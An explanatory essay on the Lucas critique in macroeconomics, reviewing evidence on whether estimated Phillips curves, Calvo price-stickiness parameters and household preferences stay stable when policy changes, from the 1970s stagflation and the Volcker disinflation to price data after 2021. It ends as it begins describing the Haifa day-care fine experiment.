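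Lucas expected two parts of the model to hold when policy changed. He thought the supply response should be fairly stable over time and similar in countries at a similar level of development, and he saw no reason for the relative price variance to depend on how a government manages demand. He therefore predicted that in countries where total spending is erratic, sellers would give less weight to price rises, and extra spending would mostly raise prices. He tested this in a 1973 paper using annual data on eighteen countries from the early 1950s to 1967. In the United States, an extra 1 per cent of growth in total money spending went with about 0.9 per cent more output in the same year. In Argentina it went with about 0.01 per cent.

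The difference is striking and in the predicted direction, but only Argentina and Paraguay had very erratic spending, so the test depends heavily on two countries. Firms in countries with high inflation probably also change their prices more often, and this alone would make extra spending raise prices rather than output.

Another weakness of the story about confused sellers is that booms and recessions last for years, whereas the confusion should clear up quickly because governments publish price indexes every month. Most later models therefore explain the trade-off by firms' reluctance to change prices. The problem with the fitted curve remains in those models, because a firm that sets a price for the coming year also has to consider future inflation.

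### Oil shocks or expectations

The American Phillips curve had already moved by 1971, when inflation was about 4.4 per cent and unemployment 5.9 per cent. Inflation reached 12 per cent in December 1974 and more than 14 per cent in March 1980, and unemployment peaked at 9 per cent in 1975. Lucas wrote that the models had roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation but had missed the shift in the curve that followed. In 1979 he and Sargent wrote that, according to the models, a decade with such inflationary policy should have had the lowest average unemployment since the 1940s, but it had the highest since the 1930s. They called this "econometric failure on a grand scale".

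Most of the economists who had built the models were Keynesians, who think that governments can steady an economy by managing total spending. They generally accepted that a change of policy could change people's behaviour. Franco Modigliani said that he had no objection in principle, but he objected to how Lucas's followers applied the point. He found it implausible that ordinary people knew how fast the money supply was growing or what would follow from it. Klein wanted to survey people about their expectations and then model how those expectations formed.

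The Keynesians also had their own explanation for stagflation, the combination of high inflation and high unemployment. Oil prices jumped after October 1973, and food prices rose sharply too. Such shocks raise firms' costs and reduce output, so inflation and unemployment can rise together even if nobody has changed their decision rule. Goutsmedt and colleagues collected the evidence the Keynesians offered for this explanation. In Klein's simulations with the Wharton model, a large forecasting model, a change in government spending or taxes produced the usual trade-off between inflation and unemployment, while a rise in food or fuel prices increased both. Otto Eckstein used another large model to rank six causes of stagflation, placing energy first, food second, monetary policy third and the government's budgets of 1969–74 last.

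Alan Blinder tested Lucas's explanation more directly. If people had changed how they forecast inflation, the coefficients on past inflation in the fitted curve should have shifted, and he found no sign that they had. He conceded that the original curve had failed in the 1970s, but said that economists soon repaired it by adding variables such as oil prices.

These replies show that supply shocks could have caused most of the trouble after 1973, but they don't show that expectations played no part. Klein's and Eckstein's simulations kept the models' equations fixed, when the dispute was about whether those equations had changed. Klein also acknowledged that the Wharton model had underestimated inflation until its builders gave it proper energy and farming sectors, so its later success was partly in explaining events that had happened before it was revised. And oil shocks can't account for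 the figures of 1971. But Lucas and Sargent never measured how much of the shift came from expectations. Stanley Fischer complained in 1983, with some justification, that the critique had triumphed without detailed empirical support.

### The Volcker disinflation

A change in monetary policy soon provided a better test. Paul Volcker became chair of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, in August 1979, and in October the Fed began letting interest rates move much more to control the growth of the money supply. The rate at which banks lend to each other overnight reached about 19 per cent in 1981.

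Economists often summarise the Fed's policy with a Taylor rule, which sets the short-term interest rate according to inflation and the *output gap*, the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can sustain. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, quotes John Taylor's estimates of how the Fed's rule changed. Between 1960 and 1979 the Fed raised its rate by an estimated 0.81 points for each extra point of inflation, and between 1987 and 1997 by 1.53 points. Its response to each extra point of the output gap rose from 0.25 to 0.77 points.

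The difference between 0.81 and 1.53 matters because borrowers care about the *real* interest rate, the rate they pay minus the inflation they expect. If inflation rises by a point and people expect it to last, the real rate falls by 0.19 points under the first rule, so borrowing becomes cheaper when prices are rising too fast. Under the second rule, the real rate rises by 0.53 points.

If the old Phillips curves were right, bringing inflation down would require a lot of unemployment. The economist Arthur Okun surveyed several of them in 1978. On average, an extra point of unemployment for one year would lower inflation by 0.3 points, with individual estimates ranging from a sixth of a point to half a point. Followers of Lucas hoped that if people understood and believed the new policy, expected inflation would fall at once and the curve would shift down without a long recession.

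Unemployment rose to 10.8 per cent at the end of 1982. If 6 per cent was normal for the time, the country had about 12.7 point-years of extra unemployment between 1980 and 1985, a point-year being one extra percentage point for one year. By Okun's average figure this should have lowered inflation by about 4 points, and by the most optimistic estimate by about 6. Inflation, measured by the price index for the whole of GDP, fell by roughly 6 points, from about 9 per cent to a little over 3. So the disinflation took less unemployment than most of the old curves implied, but still a great deal. The comparison is rough, since changes in oil prices and in the normal rate of unemployment also affect it, and the Fed had briefly relaxed its policy in 1980, which gave people reason to doubt that it would persist. In 1984 Olivier Blanchard tested for a break in the curve and concluded that the traditional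 version was still relevant.

Jonathon Hazell, Juan Herreño, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson reached a different view in 2022 by comparing American states. Because the states share a central bank, changes in beliefs about the Fed's long-run policy affect them all and cancel out in the comparison, leaving the effect of a state's own unemployment on its own prices. They found that this effect was small, even in the early 1980s. If so, high unemployment could not have caused most of the fall in inflation, which they attributed mainly to changing expectations about long-run monetary policy. Professional forecasters also lowered their long-run inflation forecasts by several points over the 1980s. This is probably the best evidence that Lucas's mechanism was at work after 1979, with the curve's constant shifting while its slope changed only modestly.

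### Looking for the break in the equations

Economists had meanwhile been checking whether fitted equations broke when policy changed. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no empirical support for the critique. Many of the articles that examined evidence used a test of *super exogeneity*. An explanatory variable, such as the interest rate in an equation for how much money people hold, is super exogenous if the equation's coefficients stay the same when the process that generates the variable changes. To test this, a researcher looks for a time when the interest rate began to behave differently and checks whether the money equation changed too. Ericsson and Irons ran such a test on British money demand and rejected the critique in that case. *An empirical critique of the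 Lucas critique* (2000), a statistical review of this literature, also reported that support for the critique disappeared once one discounted models with questionable specifications.

A test that finds no break is informative only if it would have detected a real one. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, checked this in an artificial economy where households and firms optimise and respond to policy changes, so that the critique was true and its effects were large. The super-exogeneity test could not detect those effects in samples of the size economists usually have. This undermines a good deal of the evidence that Ericsson and Irons had collected. Rudebusch objects that Lindé's type of artificial economy reproduces actual business cycles poorly, and that the equations he tested were very simple and few people still used them.

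In *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?* (1999, revised 2003), Estrella and Fuhrer compared the kind of model Lucas criticised with the kind his followers recommended, using American data from 1966 to 1997. Their backward-looking model predicts inflation from past inflation and the output gap, and predicts the output gap from its own past values and past real interest rates. The forward-looking models replace those past values with what people rationally expect for the next quarter, following equations derived from the choices of optimising households and firms.

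Estrella and Fuhrer estimated each model twice, once with a single set of coefficients for the whole period and once with separate sets before and after the third quarter of 1979. They allowed the Fed's rule to change in both cases. If the second version fits much better than the first, the coefficients probably changed.

For the backward-looking model the improvement was small, and chance alone would produce one at least that large 35 per cent of the time. For the simplest forward-looking model that probability was practically zero, and for a version with persistent random shocks, which fitted the data better, it was 0.15 per cent. So there was strong evidence of a break in 1979 in the forward-looking models, which were built to survive a change of policy, but not in the backward-looking model, which was expected to break.

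The details weaken this contrast. The simplest forward-looking model fitted so badly that its inflation predictions were negatively correlated with actual inflation even before the break. Its instability came entirely from the constants, and its slopes did not detectably change. By Lucas's argument, constants should shift in an equation that ignores expectations but not in one that includes expected inflation, so the model must have described either expectations or behaviour wrongly. The backward-looking model also showed some instability. When Estrella and Fuhrer searched for the most likely date of a break instead of assuming 1979, they found one in 1983 that would appear by chance only about 2 per cent of the time.

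Estrella and Fuhrer concluded that a model can be unstable even if it assumes optimising households and rational expectations, and that economists should test every model for stability before using it to choose a policy. They were careful not to say that Lucas was wrong in theory.

### How large should the break have been?

Rudebusch asked how much the old equations should have changed if Lucas was right. He built artificial economies in which people were forward-looking to different degrees, and simulated each under one Fed rule for 30 years and then another for 30 years. The rules came from three published pairs of estimates for the periods before and after about 1980. People in these economies learned of the new rule immediately and believed it would last. Rudebusch then fitted backward-looking equations to the simulated data and ran a standard test for a break at the date the rule changed.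 He repeated this 5,000 times for each combination of economy and pair of rules.

The test is designed to report a break in 5 per cent of samples when nothing has changed. In the forward-looking economies it typically reported one in about 6 per cent of samples, and never in more than 15.8 per cent. This was partly because the data were noisy, but also because the true shifts were small. One important coefficient measures how much of past inflation carries over into the present. In the economy where people looked ahead only modestly, its average estimate stayed between 0.95 and 0.99 under all six rules. Where they looked ahead a great deal, it ranged from 0.72 to 0.90.

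The critique applies in these economies because the Fed's rule affects the interest rates people expect, which in turn affect spending. If spending responds little to interest rates, even a large change in the rule hardly alters the fitted equation. Rudebusch used an estimate that a one-point rise in the real rate lowers the output gap by 0.09 points in the next quarter. When he raised this effect to 0.2 points, the test still found the break in at most 45 per cent of samples.

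This would explain how economists could find both clear changes in the Fed's behaviour and stable equations for the rest of the economy. Rudebusch limits the result to policy changes of the size seen in the past, and warns that the equations might be unsuitable for judging a rule outside that range.

Two of his choices probably made the shifts smaller. He left out changes in the constants, though he noted that a lower inflation target after 1979 would be an obvious case of the Lucas critique. In the table above, a change in average inflation changes only the constant, so his experiment omits the effect that mattered most in the original dispute. He also raised the Fed's early response to inflation from 0.81 to 1.1, because his method requires the economy to be stable under both rules, and it is not stable with a response below 1.

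In *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, Lubik and Surico (2006) model a central bank that responded only weakly to inflation before the change of policy around 1980. In their model, if people expect higher inflation for no particular reason, a weak response lets the real interest rate fall. Cheaper borrowing encourages spending, which raises prices, and the expectation comes true. Economists call this equilibrium *indeterminate* because the model's equations are consistent with many different paths of inflation. A strong response prevents these self-fulfilling episodes. The change of policy would then have altered how long inflation lasts and how much it fluctuates, and would have made the economy more stable.

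The usual tests for a break in an equation's coefficients assume that its random errors are equally large before and after it. Lubik and Surico simulated the change of policy and found that the errors of the fitted equations became smaller afterwards, which kept the tests from detecting that the coefficients had also changed. When they allowed the size of the errors to differ between the periods, they found robust evidence of a break in both the simulated data and American data.

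Their correction is hard to dispute, since everyone agrees that the American economy was calmer after the early 1980s. It is less certain that policy caused the calm. Economists who credit good luck, meaning smaller shocks, could accept the corrected test and still doubt that inflation in the 1970s was self-fulfilling. The disagreement with Rudebusch is therefore largely about whether the Fed's response in the 1970s was weak enough for expectations to drive inflation on their own.

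*Has Monetary Policy Become More Effective?* (2006) also reports a change around 1980, after which an unexpected move in interest rates had a smaller effect on the economy. Results from a structural model that reproduced both periods suggest that the Fed stabilised the economy more effectively in the later period by responding more strongly to expected inflation.

### Inflation after 2021

American inflation stayed low for decades, until consumer prices rose by 9.1 per cent in the year to June 2022. That month Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, estimated that containing inflation would take something like two years of 7.5 per cent unemployment or one year of 10 per cent, a trade-off like those in the old Phillips curves. A year later inflation was 3 per cent and unemployment was 3.6 per cent.

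Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed from 2006 to 2014, and Blanchard argued in 2023 that most of the surge in inflation had come from jumps in commodity prices and shortages in particular industries, and only a little from a tight labour market. Inflation could therefore fall without much unemployment once those shocks passed, although they expected the smaller effect of the tight labour market to last longer. The Keynesians had said something similar about the 1970s, but policymakers now had a Phillips curve that already allowed for such shocks.

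Also in 2023, Pierpaolo Benigno and Gauti Eggertsson proposed that the curve is nearly flat in ordinary times and becomes steep when there are more vacant jobs than unemployed people, as there were in 2022. If so, cooling an overheated labour market could reduce inflation a lot with few job losses. A straight line fitted to the quiet years before 2020 would have missed this even if nobody's decision rule had changed, because the forecaster would have been using the line outside the range of its data.

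Long-run inflation expectations were also steadier this time. In the University of Michigan's survey of American households, expected inflation for the coming year rose to 5.4 per cent in the spring of 2022, but for the next five to ten years it stayed at around 3 per cent. If households had come to expect 9 per cent inflation to last, the constant in the curve would have moved as it did in the 1970s, and the Fed might have needed a recession like the one of 1982 to bring it back. Many economists credit this steadiness to the Fed's record since Volcker. If they are right, the Fed's ability to lower inflation without such a recession depended on the policy regime, and a less trusted central bank could not count on doing the same.

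## How often firms change prices: a deep parameter put to the test

Economists who accepted Lucas's argument needed models whose parts would stay the same when policy changed. Most of them turned to the *DSGE model* (dynamic stochastic general equilibrium model), which represents a whole economy as optimising households and firms facing random shocks. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott published the first influential one in 1982. *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective* (2022) describes how the economists who built its successors treated the numbers describing tastes and technologies as deep parameters. By 2007 the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the central banks of Canada, Sweden and Spain had estimated such models.

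If firms can change their prices whenever they like, monetary policy has little effect on output, so a central bank's model needs some reason for prices to lag behind. The most popular one is the *Calvo assumption*, which the economist Guillermo Calvo proposed in 1983. Every quarter, each firm has a fixed probability of being allowed to choose a new price, and otherwise it keeps the old one. If the probability of keeping the old price is c, a price lasts 1/(1 − c) quarters on average, so c = 0.75 means that prices last a year on average. The assumption isn't meant literally, but it is convenient because every price is equally likely to change, so economists don't have to keep track of how old each one is.

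When inflation is low on average, the lottery leads to a new Phillips curve. Leaving out the slight discounting of next quarter's profits, it is

inflation = expected inflation next quarter + [(1 − c)² / c] × cost pressure,

where cost pressure is the percentage by which the real cost of making one more unit exceeds its normal level. Expected inflation now appears in the equation, as Lucas wanted. But the slope depends on c. If c is 0.75, cost pressure of 1 per cent adds about 0.08 points to quarterly inflation. If c is 0.5, it adds 0.5 points, six times as much. Economists who use the model to compare policies have to assume that c will be the same under all of them.

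### Why inflation should change the number

Suppose a café pays 40 dollars to print new menus and loses 30 × g² dollars a year when its prices are g per cent above or below the best level. If all other prices rise by 1 per cent a year, the café does best to print new menus every two years. Its prices then start 1 per cent too high and end 1 per cent too low, which costs it 30 dollars a year, 20 for menus and 10 from the wrong prices.

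Now inflation rises to 8 per cent. If the café still changes its prices every two years, it loses 660 dollars a year. If it changes them every six months, it loses 120, the smallest loss it can achieve. An economist who described the café with the Calvo assumption would find that c had fallen from 0.875 to 0.5, although the printer's bill and the customers had not changed. So c is a reduced form that summarises the café's decision rule in one regime.

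Most real firms would respond less strongly than the café. They change many of their prices for their own reasons, such as a supplier's new price list, whatever the inflation rate. A fixed c might therefore be accurate enough for the range of policies a central bank considers.

### Letting the parameters drift

Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez tested this on 184 quarters of American data, from 1955 to 2000. They first estimated a DSGE model, of the kind central banks use, with all its parameters fixed. Then they re-estimated it several times, letting one parameter drift each time and assuming that the people in the model knew about the drift and planned for it.

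When they let the Fed's response to inflation drift, it rose sharply around the change of policy in 1979. When they let c drift, the average time between a firm's price decisions was long in the late 1950s, fell quickly in the 1960s, and lengthened again from the late 1970s. Prices were less rigid when inflation was rising and more rigid when it was falling, as we would expect from the café example. Wages followed a similar but less clear pattern.

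They offered three interpretations of such drift. It may be just a device for fitting the data better, but they rejected this because it gives the economist free parameters, which rational expectations was supposed to remove. It may be a real feature of the environment that people understand, such as a change in the Fed's priorities. Or it may be a sign of *misspecification*, where the model describes some part of the economy wrongly and the drifting parameter makes up for the error.

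They illustrated misspecification with an artificial economy in which people work in the first period of their lives and live off their savings in the second. Everyone's discount factor is 0.96, so they value something next period at 96 per cent of its worth now. An econometrician has data from this economy but assumes it consists of one household that lives for ever. By the paper's formula, the estimated discount factor will be about 1.10 if the population grows by 2 per cent per period, and about 1.06 if it grows by 4 per cent. When the birth rate rises, the econometrician will conclude that people have become less patient, although their discount factor is still 0.96.

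Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez too interpreted the drift in c as a sign of misspecification. The model left out energy prices and exchange rates, and the drift might have reflected their effects. Or the lottery itself might be wrong, because firms decide when to change their prices. They favoured models of *state-dependent pricing*, in which the timing of price changes depends on the firm's situation.

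They also admitted that their data were limited. The simulations in *Empirical Macroeconomics and DSGE Modeling in Statistical Perspective* show that even when a DSGE model is exactly right, centuries of data generated from it are not enough to estimate its parameters well.

### Cogley's reply

The economist Timothy Cogley discussed the paper at the conference where its authors presented it. In *Comment on "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?"* (2008), he pointed out that Lucas had said the old models were not structural, but had never said that DSGE models were. Cogley imagined an economist who has a very long run of data, with one unexpected change of policy in the middle, and estimates a DSGE model separately on each half. If the model is correct, both halves will give the true preferences and technology, and only the policy parameters will differ.

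If the model is wrong somewhere, the estimates will instead be whatever values make it fit best. After the policy changes, different values fit best, and any of the parameters may move, including those for preferences and technology. They would stay the same only if the new policy left the model's errors unchanged, and economic theory gives no reason to expect that. In the artificial economy with two generations, for example, if a new child benefit raises population growth from 2 to 4 per cent, the estimated discount factor will fall from 1.10 to 1.06. An economist could easily mistake this for a change in people's preferences.

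So a parameter that drifts in the estimates may be constant in reality, and letting one parameter drift at a time can't show which one changed. Suppose the Fed's new policy after 1979 made inflation return to its target faster. An economist holds the policy parameters fixed and lets *indexation* drift. Indexation is the extent to which firms that can't choose a new price automatically raise the old one in line with past inflation. Less indexation also makes inflation return to target faster, so the estimate of indexation will fall to fit the data, even if firms' behaviour hasn't changed.

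Cogley also found it odd to look for the effect of policy on c in a model that kept policy constant. Such a model could at most show that firms changed their timing within a stable regime. A model that let both policy and pricing drift would have addressed this, but Cogley conceded that it could not be estimated with the computing methods of the time.

There was also evidence for a constant c. In 2005 Cogley and Argia Sbordone had fitted a statistical model, with coefficients that could drift, to American inflation and firms' costs. They then looked for a single set of Calvo parameters that could reproduce the model's forecasts in five years: 1961, when inflation was low; 1978, when it was near its height; 1983, just after the Volcker disinflation; 1995; and a year in the early 2000s. They let the level around which inflation fluctuated change over time, and interpreted these changes as shifts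 in the Fed's long-run target.

With c at about 0.6 and no indexation, the Calvo model's inflation forecasts had a correlation of 0.979 with those of the unrestricted model. Cogley and Sbordone found no compelling evidence that c differed between the five years. Their estimate implies that half of all prices last less than 4.1 months, close to the 4.4 months that Mark Bils and Peter Klenow found in records of individual prices. Indexation doesn't fit those records, because it would make every firm change its price every quarter, whereas about 75% of prices stay the same from one month to the next.

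Both sides therefore accepted that drift can be a sign of misspecification. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez blamed the lottery, while Cogley suspected that they had held the wrong things fixed. Cogley's evidence is indirect, though, because a model can forecast inflation well and still be wrong about how often firms change their prices.

### Can a model with moving parameters still be useful?

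In a second *Comment on "How Structural Are Structural Parameters?"*, Schorfheide (2008) agreed that the Calvo assumption is a reduced form and that high inflation should change it, but doubted the timing of the estimated drift. In the estimates, prices were least rigid in 1965, many years before the Fed's estimated inflation target peaked, and were already much more rigid by 1980.

Schorfheide then estimated a similar DSGE model separately for three periods. The estimate of c was 0.78 for 1955–69, 0.57 for 1970–79 and 0.79 for 1987–2004. The range of plausible values for the 1970s barely overlapped with the ranges for the other two periods, which supports Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez. By the formula above, a fall in c from 0.78 to 0.57 would make the Phillips curve about five times steeper.

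But other parameters shifted as well. When Schorfheide simulated a quarter-point cut in interest rates, the ranges for how much inflation came with each extra bit of output overlapped across the three periods. Economists who each used data from a different period would have disagreed about c but given a central bank similar advice. This is only modestly reassuring, because the ranges were wide and the middle period lasted less than ten years.

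Estimates of c also differ a lot between models. Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez got 0.91 when they kept everything fixed, while Cogley and Sbordone got 0.6. An estimate of 0.91 would mean firms reconsider their prices only every eleven quarters. The gap between the two estimates is larger than the shift Schorfheide found between periods.

If some drift is unavoidable, the practical question is how much harm it does. Cogley and Yagihashi (2011), in *Are DSGE Approximating Models Invariant to Shifts in Policy?*, simulated an economy whose central bank uses a DSGE model with the wrong Phillips curve. The model's parameters were not strictly invariant, but it was still a useful guide to policy. In a follow-up with the same main title, Yagihashi (2011) changed the inflation target of a central bank whose model was wrong about credit. The parameters shifted a lot, but the extra welfare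 loss was small. Each experiment tried only one kind of error, so the results don't show that every mistake is harmless.

Canova, Ferroni and Matthes, in *Detecting and Analyzing the Effects of Time-Varying Parameters in DSGE Models*, distinguish parameters that drift for outside reasons from parameters that respond to the economy. This matters for the Lucas critique because a model with constant parameters will usually get the economy's responses to shocks wrong if a parameter responds to the economy. If the parameter drifts for outside reasons, then to a first approximation the economy still responds to other shocks in the same way, and the model will describe those responses correctly.

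They also proposed a test for drift, in which an economist fits a model with constant parameters and checks whether past data can predict its forecast errors. In simulated samples of 150 periods, the test detected parameters that responded to the economy 99 per cent of the time, and parameters that drifted independently 78 per cent of the time. The test never gave a false alarm when the model was correct. But when every parameter was constant and the model left out firms' ability to run their machines harder in good times, it gave a false alarm in 80 per cent of samples. Cogley's problem therefore affects the test too.

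### Menu costs and the inflation of 2021–23

Statistical offices record individual prices to calculate inflation, so economists can count how often prices change without estimating c from national totals. The high inflation after the pandemic let them test whether that frequency changes.

They could also test a rival to the lottery. In a *menu-cost model*, a firm can change its price whenever it likes but pays a fixed cost each time, as the café does. It waits until its price is far enough from the best one to justify the expense. The cost of a price change and the size of the shocks that hit individual firms are fixed, and the frequency of price changes results from them. Lucas helped develop this approach in a 2007 paper with Mikhail Golosov.

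*Post-Pandemic Price Flexibility in the U.S.* (Montag and Villar, 2026) is based on the records behind the American consumer price index. *Consumer Price Stickiness in the Euro Area During an Inflation Surge* (Gautier, Conflitti and colleagues, 2026) is based on about 190 million prices from nine countries. The table shows their figures, excluding temporary sales, with the quarterly c they imply and the slope from the formula above. The slopes are only a rough guide, because the formula assumes low inflation.

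| Place and time | Prices changing in a month | Implied c | Implied slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, year before the pandemic | about 10% | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| United States, early 2022 | just over 20% | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| United States, January to August 2024 | about 13% | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Euro area, 2010–19 | 8.2% | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Euro area, January 2023 | 15.7% | 0.60 | 0.27 |

The frequency roughly doubled in both places and then fell back as inflation did. The evidence changed quickly. In 2022 Montag and Villar had reported in *Price-Setting During the Covid Era* that the frequency had changed comparatively little. The American records go back to the late 1970s, when firms also changed their prices more often, so it is hard to believe that c was constant in Cogley and Sbordone's five years.

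Gautier and colleagues also tested the lottery directly. Under the Calvo assumption, a price far from its best level is no more likely to change than one that is nearly right. They estimated the gap for each price and found that the probability of a change rose with the gap, whether the price was too high or too low. The frequency of price changes also rose more for products that depended more on imported energy. When inflation is low, the two kinds of model make such similar predictions that it was hard to distinguish them using pre-pandemic data.

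It is less clear how much the extra price changes added to inflation. Gautier and colleagues estimated with a model of the economy that euro-area inflation would have peaked almost 1 percentage point lower if the frequency of price changes had not risen. Montag and Villar found that American inflation would have followed a similar path with the frequency fixed at its 2019 level, because most of the movement came from the average size of price changes, which rose as increases outnumbered cuts. But their accounting exercise keeps the sizes that firms actually chose, and firms that could change their prices less often would probably have chosen different sizes. For the United Kingdom, *Inflation and price flexibility* (2025) reports that the effects of a shock to inflation fade twice as fast in periods when prices are flexible, and that forecasters who ignore such periods tend to predict too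 little inflation, as they did after the pandemic.

The menu-cost model did better than the lottery, but it also failed part of the test. Montag and Villar set its parameters using data from 1988 to 2019. The model matched the frequency of price changes quite well from the late 1970s until the pandemic. After 2020 the frequency rose by more than 10 percentage points, while the model predicted a rise of a few points. The model also predicted that firms would cut prices less often when inflation was high, but they cut them more often.

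To match the average frequency after 2020, Montag and Villar had to lower the cost of a price change from 1.9 to 1.6 per cent of a firm's revenue and make the shocks to individual firms about a sixth larger. So the menu cost, which was supposed to explain why c moves, seems to have moved as well. They suggest that disruption may have helped firms see that they needed new prices and made customers more understanding.

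Cogley's warning applies here too. The model has only one shock that affects the whole economy, a change in total spending, while the pandemic closed some industries and overwhelmed others. If the model leaves out shocks that made firms change their prices, the estimated menu cost may fall even if the actual cost of changing a price stays the same. Even with the new values, the model couldn't reproduce how much the frequency of price changes rose and fell after 2020, so a one-time fall in the menu cost can't be the whole explanation.

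## Whether preferences stay fixed: an aggregated household and a day-care fine

Estimates of people's patience and willingness to work can change with policy, even though these seem more likely to be deep parameters than the Calvo lottery. The estimates can change either because economists derive them from totals that add up many different people, or because a policy changes what people care about.

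### The patience of an imaginary household

Fernández-Villaverde and Rubio-Ramírez give an example simple enough to work through by hand. In their artificial economy of young workers and old savers, an econometrician mistakes faster population growth for impatience.

Workers receive 70 per cent of output and the owners of capital 30 per cent. Utility is the logarithm of consumption, so with the true discount factor of 0.96 a young person saves 0.96/1.96 of their wages, or 49 per cent, whatever the return. Total saving is therefore 34.3 per cent of output. Capital wears out completely in one period, so this saving is the next period's entire capital.

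The savers then receive 30 per cent of the next period's output. For each unit saved, they get back 0.3/0.343, or 0.875, times the growth factor of output. In the long run output grows as fast as the population, so if the population grows by 2 per cent per period, they get back 0.875 × 1.02 = 0.89 units. They save at a loss because they will have no other income when they are old.

The econometrician sees that consumption per head is steady. In the paper's version, the single household that the econometrician assumes gives more weight to periods when it has more members, and it keeps consumption per head steady only if

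estimated discount factor × (1 + population growth) × return = 1.

This gives estimated discount factors of 1.10 and 1.06 for population growth of 2 and 4 per cent. A discount factor above 1 means that the household would rather consume later than now, which is the only way this model can explain saving at a loss. Faster population growth raises the return on capital because there are more workers for each unit of it. People still save the same share of output despite the higher return, which the econometrician's model can explain only if the household is less patient.

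The usual form of the condition leaves out the population term, because a growing household also has to share its savings among its new members. Without that term, the estimates would be 1.12 and 1.10, so the drift would be in the same direction but about half as large.

A model with two generations gives the right answer at any rate of population growth. The young save 49 per cent of their wages, and 0.49/0.51 is 0.96. But the econometrician has to know that only the young save and that their utility is logarithmic, and can't learn either fact from total consumption. For a real country, they would need records of saving by age and assumptions about pensions and inheritance.

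### Many workers, one representative

*Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Lucas Critique* (Chang, Kim and Schorfheide, 2010) studies the same kind of error in a more realistic model economy. All households have the same preferences, but luck makes some more productive than others, and each household either works a fixed number of hours or doesn't work at all. They can't insure against bad luck, so they save as a precaution, and they can borrow only about half a year's average earnings. The richest fifth hold 62 per cent of the wealth in the model, compared with 76 per cent in American data.

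In the simulated economy, the government taxes wages at 29 per cent and income from capital at 35 per cent, and returns 36 per cent of the revenue in equal payments to everyone. This is roughly American policy in 1984. Chang and colleagues simulated this economy under that policy and five others, with identical random shocks each time. For each policy they fitted a model with one representative household to 2,500 quarters of total output, consumption and employment.

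If the fitted parameters were deep, they would be the same under all six policies. The parameter that matters most for taxes is the labour supply elasticity, roughly the percentage by which people work more when their wages temporarily rise by 1 per cent. Its estimate was 2.14 under the 1984 policy, 1.44 when the tax on wages was 22 per cent, and 3.58 when the government returned half its revenue.

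The estimates differ because total employment depends on how many households are close to taking a job. Under the 1984 policy, 60 per cent of households work. The tax cut raises this to 64 per cent, and fewer of those still at home would respond to another small rise in wages. Larger payments have the opposite effect, reducing employment to 57 per cent.

Technology also seems to change, with productivity in the fitted model about 2 per cent lower after the tax cut. This is because the new workers are less productive than the existing ones, so output per worker falls when employment rises. The representative household discounts the future at between 2.5 and 2.8 per cent a year, depending on the policy, while the households in the simulation discount it at 6.8 per cent. As in the economy with two generations, a different motive for saving appears in the model as patience.

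As a government adviser would, Chang and colleagues then estimated the model on 200 quarters of data from the 1984 policy, assumed that preferences and technology would stay fixed, and predicted the long-run effects of the other policies. In the table, welfare is the percentage change in consumption that would be worth as much to households as the change of policy. The predictions are 90 per cent ranges, which reflect uncertainty about the model's parameters.

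| New policy | Elasticity if re-estimated | Employment, true change | Employment, predicted | Welfare, true change | Welfare, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wage tax cut to 22% | 1.44 | +6.1% | +3.0 to +3.2% | +4.5% | +6.6 to +6.7% |
| Capital tax raised to 47% | 2.23 | −0.2% | −0.3% | −2.6% | −3.5 to −3.3% |
| Half of revenue returned | 3.58 | −5.5% | −3.2 to −3.0% | +5.8% | +3.1 to +3.2% |
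| Policy of 1960 | 1.22 | +9.4% | +5.2 to +5.5% | −3.1% | +0.2 to +0.4% |
| Policy of 2004 | 2.10 | −0.2% | −0.2% | +4.1% | +3.8% |

The employment forecast for the wage tax cut is wrong by 3 percentage points, about 16 times the width of the model's range. The model also ranks the policies wrongly. It puts the tax cut first, but larger payments would do the most good because they protect people who can't insure themselves. It predicts a small gain from the 1960 policy, which is actually the worst of the five.

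An adviser would have seen no sign of trouble in the data. The representative-household model fitted the 200 quarters so well that the odds favoured it over a flexible statistical model by about ten billion to one. The good fit came partly from random shocks to the household's tastes, which accounted for 38 per cent of the variation in hours worked, although nobody's tastes changed in the simulated economy. Models of real economies also commonly include such shocks.

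One remedy is to allow for changes in the parameters. Chang and colleagues let them shift by random amounts about as large as the uncertainty in the original estimates, then predicted the effects of the tax cut and the larger payments again. The wider predicted ranges included the true changes in output and consumption, but still missed those in employment and welfare. To know how much shift to allow, an economist would need data from several policies.

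A better measure of labour would also help. When Chang and colleagues weighted each hour by the worker's productivity, the elasticity varied only between 0.54 and 0.80 across the three policies. But no statistical office could do this well, because the characteristics that surveys record explain barely 40 per cent of the differences in wages. When Chang and colleagues instead let households choose any number of hours, the estimate stayed between 0.37 and 0.38, close to the true value of 0.4. The all-or-nothing choice of whether to work therefore caused most of the problem with the estimated elasticity, though the estimated patience still changed with policy.

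The household-level description holds under all six policies because Chang and colleagues built the economy that way. Using it for a real country requires records of individual wages and wealth. It also requires assuming that policy doesn't affect the borrowing limit or fluctuations in individual productivity, but lenders might well offer more to people with a larger guaranteed income.

The size of the bias may not carry over to real economies either. The same representative model fitted to American data gave an elasticity of 0.34, far from the 2.14 in the simulation. In Cogley and Yagihashi's experiment with monetary policy, a model whose parameters shifted was still a good guide to policy. Such errors are probably most serious when a policy moves income between people whom the model treats as one, as the payments do here.

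### A fine for late parents

In all these simulations, people's actual preferences stayed the same. A field experiment in Israel raised the possibility that a policy can change the preferences themselves.

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, observed ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and when parents came late, a teacher had to wait with their children. The contract did not mention any penalty. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected more than ten minutes late, added to the monthly bill of 1,400 shekels. A babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. At the start of week 17, the six centres cancelled the fine without explanation.

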